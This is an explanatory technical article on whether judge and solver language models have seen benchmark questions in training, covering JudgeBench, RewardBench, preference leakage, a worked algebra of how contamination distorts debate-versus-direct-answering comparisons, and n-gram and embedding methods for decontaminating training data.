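# Detecting whether a judge or solver model has seen the benchmark questions, and whether that raised its accuracy

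## What it means for a judge or a solver to have seen the questions

Large language models learn from huge collections of text, most of it from the web. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, so developers can scrape the questions along with other training text. A model may therefore have been trained on a question, with or without its answer, before it is tested on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) says that scraping is the most common way this happens. Lambert adds that people also type benchmark questions into chatbots, and those conversations can become training data for later models.

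A *solver* is a model that answers benchmark questions. A *judge* is a model that decides which answer is right or better. Researchers use judges to rank models and to pick the best of several answers. Developers also use them in training, often as *reward models*, which give each answer a numerical score. A question is *seen* if it was in the model's training data, word for word or in an equivalent form, and *unseen* otherwise. *Contamination* is the presence of seen questions in a benchmark, so a benchmark that is clean for one model can be contaminated for its successor.

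Most of the research on contamination concerns solvers. Whether it carries over to judges depends partly on what the judge has to do.

### One question, three judging tasks

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) includes a multiple-choice question that asks which muscle is most active when the lower jaw moves to the right (a "right lateral excursion of the mandible"). There are ten options, A to J, and the correct one is I, the left lateral pterygoid, which pulls the left side of the jaw forward and so swings the chin to the right. A solver that half knows the anatomy could easily pick E, the same muscle on the right side, but one that remembers the answer can write "I" without knowing any anatomy.

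In the most common judging task, the judge reads a question and two responses, say one that argues for I and one that argues for E, and chooses between them. Tan and colleagues tried several prompts for this task. The plainest tells the judge only to name the better response. Another, from the Arena-Hard leaderboard, tells the judge to write its own answer before it looks at the two responses. This makes the judge a solver first, and if it remembers that the answer is "I", it can write that down and compare both responses with it. Under the plain prompt, a remembered answer could influence the choice just as easily, but the output would not show it.

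Reward models do the same task without words. The model gives each response $y$ to a question $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the higher score wins. The usual training method treats the scores as a statement about probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Training then adjusts the scores until the responses that people preferred come out ahead.

A judge can also mark a single response right or wrong. While building their benchmark, Tan and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, do this, giving it the question, the response and the correct option. A judge with the correct option mostly has to read and compare. One response to the jaw question identified the right muscle but ended in "IIIIi" instead of the required "IIIII"; the automatic text check rejected it, and GPT-4o-mini accepted it. A judge without the correct option has to work out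 the anatomy first. If it remembers the answer, it can skip that step without the experimenter noticing.

The third task puts other models' arguments before the judge. In *consultancy*, one model argues for one answer, which may be the wrong one: a consultant might make the case for E, and the judge must decide whether to believe it. In *debate*, two models argue before the judge, usually for opposing answers, here I and E. Researchers compare both with *direct answering*, the baseline in which the judge gets the question alone. A judge that remembers "I" can get the question right under all three conditions while ignoring every argument. (The word "debate" has a looser use too. Tan and colleagues apply it to ChatEval, a system in which two models discuss the responses and then each score them. Those models are joint judges, and neither has an answer to defend.)

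Tan and colleagues had the same models solve questions and judge pairs of answers to them. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. An answer that helps a model solve a question because the model remembers it could therefore plausibly help the same model as a judge. But the two scores can differ widely on particular kinds of problems. On coding problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% and judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly, and the gap was wider still for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Results on solvers are therefore a rough guide to judges, and either skill or memory could produce the close match between the overall scores.

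### Where judge benchmarks get their questions

A benchmark for judges needs questions, responses of differing quality, and labels that mark the better response. Writing all this from scratch takes a lot of work, so builders usually start from existing solver benchmarks.

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench with questions from three existing benchmarks. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a public set of 12,032 college-level exam questions. The reasoning and mathematics questions come from LiveBench, whose maintainers add new material every month so that models are less likely to have trained on it. The coding questions come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The team had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept only the questions with at least one right and one wrong response, and paired the two. Of 1,400 sampled MMLU-Pro questions, 347 met this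 condition, and the team drew 154 pairs from them. The benchmark also has 98 pairs for reasoning, 56 for mathematics and 42 for coding, for a total of 350.

When JudgeBench appeared, its responses were new but many of its questions were already public. About 44% of the pairs use questions from MMLU-Pro, a static public benchmark. The filter probably removed any questions that GPT-4o had firmly memorised, because all its responses to them would have been right. The remaining questions should therefore be less contaminated for GPT-4o than for other judges, though Tan and colleagues did not build the filter for that purpose or test for the effect.

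RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, reuses more existing material. Its core subsets total 2,985 prompts, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. The chat sections reuse prompts and responses from the public benchmarks AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and LLMBar. The reasoning section takes 984 coding items from HumanEvalPack, which already contained a working and a buggy solution for each. It takes another 447 items from PRM800K, a public dataset of model-written solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, and pairs a wrong solution with the reference answer. Many of these response pairs, or at least one response in them, were therefore online before RewardBench existed. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that contamination is possible where developers have trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data.

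The best reward models score up to 97% on RewardBench's reasoning items but only up to 64% on JudgeBench, where a Skywork model has the top score. Tan and colleagues say the 97% is probably due to contamination, because developers now widely train reward models on PRM800K, but they did not test this. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench's mathematics items from the test portion of PRM800K, so a developer who trained only on the training portion would not have shown the model those solutions. The gap may have other causes. JudgeBench may be harder, and a reward model could score well on RewardBench's mathematics items by telling the style of the human-written reference answers from that of the model-written wrong ones. Lambert and colleagues warn of such spurious cues in the reasoning section.

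Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to avoid reusing questions from earlier benchmarks. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased messages from real chatbot users, and the team checked its prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original *RewardBench*. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, because the new benchmark also has harder subjects and requires the judge to find one good response among four instead of two. The change in format alone can lower scores considerably. For example, a judge that knows the answer to 60% of the items and guesses on the rest would score 80% with two responses and 70% with four. The prompts are also "unseen" only in the sense that they are new to public evaluations, since nobody can check them against the training data of every model on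 the leaderboard.

### How much of the item the judge saw

Having seen a question helps a judge much more if the training data also included the answer. If the data contained the jaw question without its answer, the judge may recognise the wording, but nothing in that text favours I over E. If the data contained the question with its answer, the judge has what it needs for all three tasks, provided it can recall the answer and connect it to the response it is judging.

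The data may also have contained the same pair of responses, with a label for the better one. The judge can then pick the winner by recognising its text, without working out which muscle is correct. For reward models this is the most direct exposure, because training on a labelled pair pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's, and the benchmark measures that ordering. JudgeBench's pairs could not have been in the data of models that finished training before its release, but they may have been in the data of later models.

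Searches of open training datasets have found benchmark questions in them. Before training Tülu 3, an open model, its developers searched popular training sets for runs of eight words or word pieces that also appeared in their test prompts. According to Lambert, they found questions from MATH in the dataset NuminaMath, from the coding benchmark HumanEval in Evol-CodeAlpaca, and from TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback, a dataset developers often use to train reward models. RewardBench's mathematics items also come from MATH. A reward model built from a solver trained on NuminaMath could therefore have seen some of those questions with an answer without ever seeing RewardBench's pairs of answers.

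### In the data, in memory, in the score

The claim that a question was in a model's training data often comes with two separate claims, that the model remembers the question and that the memory raised its score. *Memorisation* is the model's ability to recall a seen question or its answer. *Inflation* is the model's measured accuracy minus the accuracy it would have had if it had seen none of the questions. If a judge picks the right response in 80 of 100 pairs, and would have picked it in 74 without the exposure, inflation is 6 percentage points. The accuracy without exposure is hard to determine because, in most cases, nobody has trained a version of the model that hasn't seen the questions.

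A model can be trained on the jaw question without memorizing it. For example, a dentistry student might post the question on a forum, and the page might appear only once among trillions of words of training data, leaving the model unable to recall the options or the correct letter. Another model may be able to recite the question and its answer, but also have learned the anatomy from textbooks well enough to prefer the response for I anyway. In that case, memorization doesn't raise its accuracy on this question.

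Experiments on solvers show both gaps. *Data Contamination (2022)* trained models on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test questions. It separately measured how well the models had memorised the labels and how much better they did on seen than on unseen questions, which it calls exploitation. Memorisation did not guarantee exploitation, and both depended on details such as the learning rate and where the questions appeared in the training data.

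*Hubble* (2025), which also tested solvers, put known numbers of copies of test questions into the training data. One copy was enough to raise accuracy on the benchmarks PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. But on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references in sentences, models did worse on seen questions than on unseen ones when the format differed from the one in the training data. This matters for judges because judging also changes the format. The training data may contain the jaw question followed by "I", while the judge sees it wrapped in instructions and followed by two long responses. The solver results are mixed, so whether memory carries over to the judging format has to be measured on judges.

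### Why researchers need proxies

Checking directly whether a question was in the training data requires access to that data, which most developers do not release. Lambert writes that outsiders cannot know which of the public benchmarks used to compare leading models the developers trained on and which they held back. Researchers therefore rely on a *proxy*, an observable signal used in place of the data. A *flagged question* is one that a proxy marks as probably seen. *Decontamination* means removing seen questions from the training data or the test, or correcting the score for them.

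When some training data are open, researchers can search them for text that overlaps with the benchmark, though *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) warns that this can produce many false alarms. When the data are closed, they can prompt the model to reproduce a test question word for word, which works only if memorisation is strong, or examine the probabilities it assigns to the benchmark's text. They can also compare its accuracy on old questions with its accuracy on reworded or newer ones, though Lambert cautions that unstable scores on reworded questions do not confirm contamination and may only reflect training on a particular format. For a judge, they can also withhold the source text or arguments on which the verdict should depend and measure how often it is still right. Training models with and without the questions and comparing their accuracy comes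 closest to directly observing whether seeing the questions raised it.

### Preference leakage is a different problem

A judge can also give misleading scores on questions it has never seen. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that score a student model trained on data written by a related model, the teacher. The teacher may be the judge itself, one may descend from the other through further training, or both may belong to the same model family. The student picks up the teacher's habits of style, format and wording, and the judge prefers them. Preference leakage is the resulting rise in the student's score, compared with the score from an equally capable judge unrelated to the teacher.

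In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate student on each set of answers, and the three teachers then judged the students against each other on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. Write $WR(i,j)$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$, and $AVG(i,j)$ for the mean of $WR(i,i)$ and $WR(i,j)$. The preference leakage score is

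$$PLS(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{WR(i,i)-AVG(i,j)}{AVG(i,j)} + \frac{WR(j,j)-AVG(j,i)}{AVG(j,i)}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that same student 40%, the score is 20%. The averages over the two benchmarks were:

| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
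| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Four of these six measurements on judges are large, but all four involve Gemini. The effect nearly disappears between GPT-4o and Llama, so its size seems to depend heavily on the pair of models.

Contamination and preference leakage call for different remedies. Fresh questions protect against contamination but not preference leakage, since a judge can recognise a familiar style in an answer to any question. Using an unrelated judge avoids preference leakage, but that judge may still have seen every question in the benchmark. JudgeBench largely avoids preference leakage because both responses in a pair come from the same model, so neither has a closer family resemblance to the judge, but its inherited questions are still exposed to contamination.

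## What seen questions would do to a judge's accuracy, in theory

In the LessWrong post *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) summarised their team's recent research, including debate experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In these experiments, a judge model answered two-choice questions from public benchmarks, either alone or after reading arguments by other, usually stronger, models. When weak judges had the same information as the debaters, they did no better with a debate than without one, contrary to what many in the field expected.

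Osaid Nasir, a reader who was thinking of repeating the experiments with Llama models, asked in the comments whether the team had checked that the test questions had not leaked into the pretraining data (the general text that a model learns from first). A team member replied that they weren't sure but doubted that anyone had checked in depth. They said that checking would be hard and didn't seem important for comparing methods, since leaked questions would affect all the methods, "hopefully to similar extents".

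Nasir wondered whether leaked questions would still bias the results. He argued that debate should beat consultancy if the judge has not seen the questions, because it then needs the arguments, but that the two protocols should tie if it has seen them and can answer from memory. The team member thought this was plausible but not the main explanation. No method came near 100% accuracy, so the judge could not have memorised every question, and Nasir's explanation would not apply to the rest. The team member agreed that leakage would have some effect but suspected that the choice of prompts mattered more. Nasir accepted the point about memorisation.

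Nasir had confused two comparisons. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but they found no clear advantage over direct answering on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. His mechanism still fits the comparison with direct answering, because a judge that remembers the answer to a question gets it right on its own, and a debate can't improve its accuracy on that question.

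The two informal defences in the comment thread are that leakage affects all protocols about equally and that scores well below 100% rule out a large effect. A little algebra shows how far each one holds.

### Accuracy as a mixture

Suppose that a judge has seen a share $m$ of the benchmark's questions. It is right on a fraction $s$ of the seen questions and a fraction $u$ of the unseen ones. Its measured accuracy is then

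$$A = m\,s + (1-m)\,u$$

Take a judge that has seen 30% of the questions and gets 95% of those right, with or without a debate. On unseen questions it gets 60% right when it answers directly and 70% right after a debate. (These numbers are made up for illustration.) Its two scores would be

$$A_{\text{direct}} = 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.60 = 0.705$$

$$A_{\text{debate}} = 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.70 = 0.775$$

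Debate really improves this judge's accuracy by 10 points, but the experimenter measures an improvement of 7.

The formula also gives the inflation if we assume that the seen questions are no easier or harder than the rest. The judge would then have scored $u$ on the whole benchmark had it seen none of the questions, so inflation is $A - u = m(s-u)$, which is 10.5 points for direct answering and 7.5 points for debate. This assumption is not safe, because the questions that people copy around the web may well be the easy ones. If the judge could have answered 80% of the seen questions directly without exposure, the inflation of direct answering would be only $0.3 \times (0.95 - 0.80)$, or 4.5 points. Inflation can also be negative if $s$ is lower than the judge would have scored on the seen questions without exposure, as happened to solvers in *Hubble* when the format of the WinoGrande questions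 changed.

The accuracy on seen questions, $s$, is an average over those the judge remembers and those it has forgotten. Suppose it remembers a fraction $r$ of them, always answers those correctly, and is as accurate on the rest as on unseen questions. Then $s = r + (1-r)u$. With $u = 0.60$, an $s$ of 0.95 means that the judge remembers 87.5% of the seen questions, which is a lot for text that may have appeared once or twice in training. If it remembers only 20%, $s$ is 0.68, and the inflation of direct answering falls from 10.5 points to 2.4, even though the training data contains the same questions.

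### Equal memory does not mean equal inflation

In the example, leakage doesn't cancel out of the comparison, contrary to what the first defence would suggest, even though the judge's memory ($m$ and $s$) is the same under both protocols. Memory adds 10.5 points to accuracy under direct answering but only 7.5 under debate, because it helps most where the judge would otherwise have done worst. The measured gap is therefore three points smaller than it would be without leakage.

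Subtracting one score from the other gives the general rule. The term $ms$ is the same in both and drops out, which leaves

$$A_{\text{debate}} - A_{\text{direct}} = (1-m)\,(u_{\text{debate}} - u_{\text{direct}})$$

If memory works equally well under both protocols, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by the share of unseen questions. It therefore has the same sign as the real gap, unless the judge has seen every question, in which case it is zero. So the first defence is partly right. Contamination can make debate look less useful than it is, but it can't make a helpful debate look harmful or a useless one look helpful.

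The protection covers comparisons between protocols with one judge, but not comparisons between judges. Kenton and colleagues used four judges (Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5), and there is no reason to expect that all four had seen the same questions. If two judges both get 60% of unseen questions right, but one has seen 30% of the benchmark and the other none of it, they score 70.5% and 60% in direct answering. An experimenter could easily mistake this gap for a difference in skill. Kenton and colleagues report that judging ability roughly tracked the models' reported capabilities. This would be expected if stronger models are better judges, but exposure to public benchmarks could also raise both judging accuracy and reported capabilities.

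Averaging over tasks introduces a milder version of the same problem, since the judge may have seen much of one benchmark and nothing of another. Suppose debate truly improves accuracy by 10 points on each of five tasks, and the judge has seen 60% of the questions in one task and none in the others. The measured gap is 4 points on that task and 10 on the rest, for an average of 8.8. If debate helps only on the contaminated task, the true average is 2 points but the measured average is 0.8, which few experiments could distinguish from zero.

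### What a score below 100% rules out

The second defence is sound, but only against the possibility that a judge remembered every answer and used what it remembered. Such a judge would score close to 100%, and no judge in the study did. The study's other main result independently supports this defence. Kenton and colleagues found a difference between debate and consultancy, whereas a judge that answered everything from memory would have done equally well under both.

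But ruling out total memorisation leaves plenty of room below it. Solving the mixture formula for the share of seen questions gives

$$m = \frac{A-u}{s-u}$$

For a given score $A$, and with $s$ higher than $A$, this share is largest when $u$ is smallest: the worse the judge is at unseen questions, the more seen ones it must have had to reach its score. On a two-choice question a judge can get half right by guessing, so $u$ should be at least 0.5. Putting in that minimum gives an upper bound:

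$$m \le \frac{A-0.5}{s-0.5}$$

For the direct-answering score of 0.705 and an $s$ of 0.95, the bound is 0.205 / 0.45, or about 46%. A judge could therefore have seen almost half of the benchmark, answered 95% of those questions correctly, and still scored only 70.5% overall.

The bound depends on how well the judge does on what it has seen:

| Measured accuracy | Largest possible share seen, if $s$ = 0.95 | Largest possible share seen, if $s$ = 0.80 |
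|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 33% |
| 70.5% | 46% | 68% |
| 80% | 67% | 100% |

The weaker the memory, the less we can infer about exposure from a middling score. A judge could have seen all the questions, remembered few of them, and scored 70.5%. The team member claimed only that the judge had not *memorised* some of the questions, and that claim holds. Setting $s$ to 1 gives an upper limit of 41% on the share of questions the judge could have memorised.

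The maximum share of seen questions also depends on the number of options. Guessing on four-choice questions yields 25%, so the same 70.5% accuracy would allow up to 65% seen questions at an $s$ of 0.95. Kenton and colleagues cut multiple-choice questions down to the correct answer and one random wrong one, which makes a given score more informative about contamination than on the original benchmark.

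The bound fails if the judge does worse than chance on unseen questions. This can happen when a benchmark's questions were chosen to tempt people or models into a particular wrong answer. TruthfulQA, one of the tasks in the study, consists of such questions. If $u$ were 0.40, a judge that scored 70.5% would have seen 55% of the benchmark, well above the bound.

### How large a real gap the scores could hide

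The two defences are more useful together than apart. Equal memory means that the real gap is the measured gap divided by $1-m$, and the bound limits $m$. For the example's two measured scores, 70.5% and 77.5%, and an $s$ of 0.95 under both protocols, the possibilities run as follows:

| Share of questions seen | Direct answering, unseen questions | Debate, unseen questions | Real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
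| 0% | 70.5% | 77.5% | 7.0 points |
| 15% | 66.2% | 74.4% | 8.2 points |
| 30% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 points |
| 46% | 50.0% | 62.9% | 12.9 points |

Every row produces the same two scores, so the scores alone are not enough to determine which row is true. However, no row has a gap above 12.9 points, so contamination could be hiding nearly half of the benefit of debate here, but not a benefit several times as large as the measured one.

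The same reasoning supports the team member when the measured gap is exactly zero. Zero divided by any nonzero number is zero, so equal memory cannot explain why debate shows no advantage, unless the judge has seen the whole benchmark. Shah and colleagues thought the results were disappointing because the models were not very good at judging debates, even though the debaters' arguments were quite good. In the formula, their explanation means that $u_{\text{debate}}$ was low because the judge made poor use of what it read, which would happen with or without seen questions.

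Even a measured gap of zero has a margin of error, and dividing by $1-m$ widens that margin. If the margin runs from −4 to +4 points and the judge may have seen up to 46% of the questions, the real gap could be anywhere from about −7 to +7 points.

### The cost in sample size

A smaller gap is also harder to detect, because the number of questions an experiment needs is proportional to the inverse square of the gap. If seen questions made up 30% of the benchmark and reduced the gap from 10 points to 7, the experiment would need $(10/7)^2$, or about 2.04, times as many questions.

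The exact factor depends on the design. Suppose the experimenter tests each protocol on its own sample of questions and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing 60% with 70% then takes about 350 questions per protocol, and comparing 70.5% with 77.5% takes about 610. The factor is 1.7 rather than 2 because scores further from 50% vary slightly less from sample to sample. The increase can be smaller if the judge answers the same questions under both protocols. If the judge's verdict on every seen question is the same with and without the debate, those questions add nothing to the comparison, and the experiment needs about 1.4 times as many questions to include the original number of unseen ones.

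Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions per task, or 640 for the five text tasks in which judge and debaters had the same information. By the first of these calculations, 640 questions are just about enough to detect the example's 7-point gap, while 128 are far too few to detect either that gap or the full 10-point one. If the real effect were smaller, with debate raising accuracy on unseen questions from 60% to 65%, the separate-samples design would need about 1,470 questions per protocol without contamination and about 2,560 with it.

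Researchers in this area mostly work with small effects. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a report of later experiments on code and logic, describes earlier findings as small or null in settings where the judge can see the same information as the debaters. A version of Nasir's worry therefore remains despite the algebra. Equal memory can't erase a real advantage, but it can shrink a modest one until the experiment is too small to detect it, and researchers then report "no significant difference".

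### When arguments override memory

Everything so far depends on $s$ being the same under both protocols, and there is no strong reason to think it is. In a debate, one of the two debaters always argues against the correct answer, which may weaken the effect of the judge's memory in a way that direct answering does not.

Take the jaw question from JudgeBench, in a two-choice version. A judge that dimly associates it with the left lateral pterygoid will probably pick that muscle when asked directly. In a debate the same judge also reads several rounds of fluent anatomy in favour of the right one, and it may change its mind. Suppose this happens often enough that accuracy on seen questions falls from 95% to 70% under debate, while everything else in the example stays as it was:

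$$A_{\text{debate}} = 0.3 \times 0.70 + 0.7 \times 0.70 = 0.70$$

Direct answering still scores 0.705. Debate raises this judge's accuracy by 10 points on the questions it hasn't seen, yet scores lower than direct answering in the experiment.

A fall to 70% is plausible, because this judge scores 70% on unseen questions after a debate. The order reverses if the judge decides seen questions on the arguments, as it does unseen ones and as a debate judge is supposed to. Having seen the questions then still inflates its accuracy by 10.5 points in direct answering, but not in debate. The assumption of similar effects is therefore least safe for a judge that decides on the arguments.

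With different values of $s$ the measured gap becomes

$$A_{\text{debate}} - A_{\text{direct}} = (1-m)\,(u_{\text{debate}} - u_{\text{direct}}) - m\,(s_{\text{direct}} - s_{\text{debate}})$$

The first term is the shrunken real gap from before, and the second is the loss on seen questions. They cancel when accuracy on seen questions drops by $(1-m)/m$ times the real gap. In the example, that is a drop of 23 points, from 95% to about 72%. If the judge has seen only 10% of the benchmark, the required drop is 90 points, which is unrealistic. If it has seen 46%, the required drop is about 12 points. A smaller real gap takes a smaller drop to cancel. If debate really helps by 3 points and the judge has seen 30% of the questions, a drop of 7 points is enough.

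This is also how contamination could produce the null result that Nasir asked about. Memory can turn a real advantage into a tie if it helps more in direct answering, but not if it helps equally. The tie requires only that some questions were seen, not that the whole benchmark was memorised, so accuracies would stay well below 100% and the ceiling argument doesn't apply.

A little evidence suggests that debate can lead a judge to abandon correct answers. Kenton and colleagues found that, when judges had the same information as the debaters, both their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, and their weakest, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate than alone. They attribute Gemini's result to the debaters being the same model as the judge, so that it had nothing to learn from them, and Gemma's to its being too weak to learn much from any protocol. These results don't test memory, because overall accuracy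 would drop in the same way whether the judge abandoned answers it remembered or answers it had worked out.

A judge could also fail to recall a memorised answer in a debate even if no one persuades it that the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning favours direct answering, because most benchmarks and many user requests take that form, while debate transcripts are unfamiliar. Recall may similarly depend on format, as the WinoGrande results in *Hubble* suggest for solvers, and a debate puts several rounds of argument between the question and the verdict.

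Memory could also help the judge more after a debate than in direct answering. One debater argues for the correct answer, and its argument might remind the judge of something it would not have recalled from the question alone. Suppose 30% of the questions are seen, and the judge's accuracy on them is 80% in direct answering and 95% after a debate. On unseen questions, its accuracy is 60% either way. The overall scores are then 66% and 70.5%, so debate appears to help by 4.5 points even though it does not help on unseen questions. Neither the exchange nor the study provides evidence on whether this happens, but the possibility means that contamination could inflate a positive result for debate, contrary to what the formula for equal memory implies.

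### When the debaters have seen the questions

Nasir asked about the judge's memory, but the debaters are also language models, usually stronger ones trained on more data. Suppose the judge has seen none of the questions and the debaters have seen 30% of them. The judge's direct-answering score is unaffected, because the debaters play no part in it, but the debate score may well change. A debater that remembers a worked solution can present it step by step, while its opponent has to argue against a solution both may recognise as correct.

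If the judge gets 85% of those debates right and 70% of the others, its debate score is $0.3 \times 0.85 + 0.7 \times 0.70 = 0.745$. Direct answering stays at 60%, so debate appears to help by 14.5 points when it would help by 10 on questions new to everyone. The judge's own inflation is zero by definition, since it has seen none of the questions, but contamination has still raised the measured benefit of debate. The first defence fails completely here because the leak affects debate but not direct answering.

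Debate experiments test whether a weak judge can benefit from models that know more than it does, and a debater that remembers the solution arguably qualifies. But the result may not generalise to questions whose answers nobody has written down, where researchers hope debate will work, because debaters would have to argue those without a remembered solution. Memory could also help the dishonest debater, if knowing the correct solution helps it find the step that is easiest to attack. That would bias the result against debate.

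The effect is easier to trace in *open consultancy*, a variant in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally convinced whether or not the consultant had chosen correctly, so the judge's accuracy depends heavily on the consultant's. If a consultant remembers the answers to 30% of the benchmark and gets 80% of the remaining questions right, it chooses correctly 86% of the time, and a judge that always agrees with it also scores 86%. The judge gains 6 points from the consultant's contamination, which a search of the judge's own training data would not detect.

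## Searching training data for the questions

Researchers who have a model's training data can search it for benchmark questions. Developers mostly run these searches on data for general-purpose models, and any accuracy figures they report are for solvers. A match also means that a judge has trained on the question if the judge is the same model or was built from it.

### Matching runs of words

The simplest method looks for runs of consecutive words, known as *n-grams*, that the question and a training document share. A program puts both texts into lower case and cuts them into every possible run of $n$ words. It then computes

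$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{runs of the question that also occur in the document}}{\text{all runs of the question}}$$

and flags the question if the overlap reaches a threshold.

Take a short version of the jaw question: "Which muscle is most active during a right lateral excursion of the mandible?" It has 13 words and therefore six runs of eight words, from "which muscle is most active during a right" to "during a right lateral excursion of the mandible". With a threshold of 50%, four possible training texts would give these results:

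| Training text | Shared runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A forum post that copies the question | 6 of 6 | Flagged, correctly |
| The same post with "in" instead of "during" | 0 of 6 | Missed |
| "When the lower jaw swings to the right, which muscle works hardest? The left lateral pterygoid." | 0 of 6 | Missed |
| "Which muscle is most active during a right lateral bend of the trunk?" | 2 of 6 | Not flagged, correctly |

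The search misses the third text even though it reveals the answer. It misses the second because of a single word, "during", which is the sixth of thirteen and therefore appears in all six runs. In a long question, one changed word stops at most eight runs from matching and the others still match, so short multiple-choice questions are easier to miss.

Stock phrases cause the opposite error, false matches. Suppose the benchmark stores the question together with the exam instruction "Choose the one alternative that best completes the statement or answers the question". The item now has 26 words and 19 eight-word runs, six of which fall entirely within the instruction. Any worksheet that prints this instruction shares 32% of the item's runs, whatever its subject. The instruction is 13 words long, so a rule that flags any 13-word match would flag the jaw question if a geography quiz printed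 the same instruction.

Requiring a longer run of matching words reduces accidental matches but misses more edited copies. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared two safety benchmarks for AI agents with the data used to train a safety filter, measuring overlap at seven run lengths. The overlap was noticeable for short runs, mostly because of common words, and fell to zero at ten words. The study claims only that the data contained no verbatim copies, and this result is good evidence for that.

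*CHIMERA* (2026) introduces a set of synthetic training questions and reports that they share no runs of eight or 13 words with GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and almost none with another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. It concludes that the gains from its data are unlikely to come from contamination. But the lack of shared phrases is only weak evidence against paraphrases, and a model that writes synthetic questions could easily paraphrase test questions it has memorized. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes removing 4,187 training samples after searching for shared eight-word phrases, comparing meanings and checking close cases by hand, but still acknowledges that it can't rule out all leakage.

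### Giving rare runs more weight

A search can discount stock phrases by giving common runs less weight. A standard choice for the weight of a run $g$ is

$$w(g) = \log\frac{N}{d_g}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents and $d_g$ is the number that contain $g$. The overlap is then the total weight of the shared runs divided by the total weight of all the question's runs. Suppose that each of the six instruction runs occurs in a million documents out of a billion, and each of the other 13 in only ten. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 3 and 8, and the worksheet's overlap falls from 32% to 18/122, or about 15%.

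*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) used a search of this kind to clean the pretraining data of six open models. The search matches runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words), gives rare runs more weight, requires a closer match for short items, and removes text that scores 0.85 or higher. It still misses paraphrases and translations, because they have no matching runs to weight. This matters because the pretraining data include about ten trillion tokens of synthetic text, some of it rewritten from existing material.

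The gap may also matter more as models improve. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates in training. They studied pretraining in general and did not measure this effect on judges.

### Comparing meanings

To find paraphrases, researchers use *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For a question with embedding $q$ and a training text with embedding $t$, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

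$$\cos(q,t) = \frac{q \cdot t}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

The jaw question and its paraphrase should score close to 1, but a question with a different answer, such as which muscle closes the jaw, might also score high.

*What Should We Remove?* (2026) compared eight ways of removing benchmark questions from data for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. One method removed every item whose similarity to a benchmark question was at least 0.80, and 88% of the sampled removals should have been kept. Another method had a language model decide the ambiguous cases. It made few wrong removals and missed few items that should have been removed, though the study could count misses only among the candidates its search had retrieved.

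Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) got a very different result near the same threshold. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, they found that 60–85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates. The two studies searched different data, and one counted removed items while the other counted pairs, so the figures don't contradict each other. But they suggest that a threshold that works for one dataset may fail on another.

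Several pipelines therefore use embeddings only to find candidate pairs of texts and then have a language model read each pair. *IronLLM* (2026), for example, sends pairs with a similarity above 0.8 to a language model and then to human reviewers. Papers often call this model a judge, but "checker" is less confusing because the model compares texts and does not decide which answer is right.

### The Nemotron 3.5 pipeline

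In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA (2026) combined all three methods to clean the data for the later training stages of its Nemotron 3.5 models. The pipeline removes boilerplate, measures overlap in runs of 8 and 13 words, and compares embeddings of short overlapping chunks. For each benchmark question, it keeps the top 20 training samples by combined score and the top two on each signal. Claude Opus 4.6 checks a pair if its word overlap is at least 0.5 or its embedding similarity is at least 0.75.

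The checker picks one of six labels. For the jaw question, they might apply as follows:

| Label | Training text that would fit |
|---|---|
| Direct copy | The question itself, perhaps with minor edits |
| Paraphrase | "When the lower jaw swings to the right, which muscle works hardest?" |
| Answer leakage | A question about what every jaw muscle does during this movement |
| Method leakage | The same question about a movement to the left |
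| Style overlap | A question about the nerves of the jaw |
| No contamination | A question about contract law |

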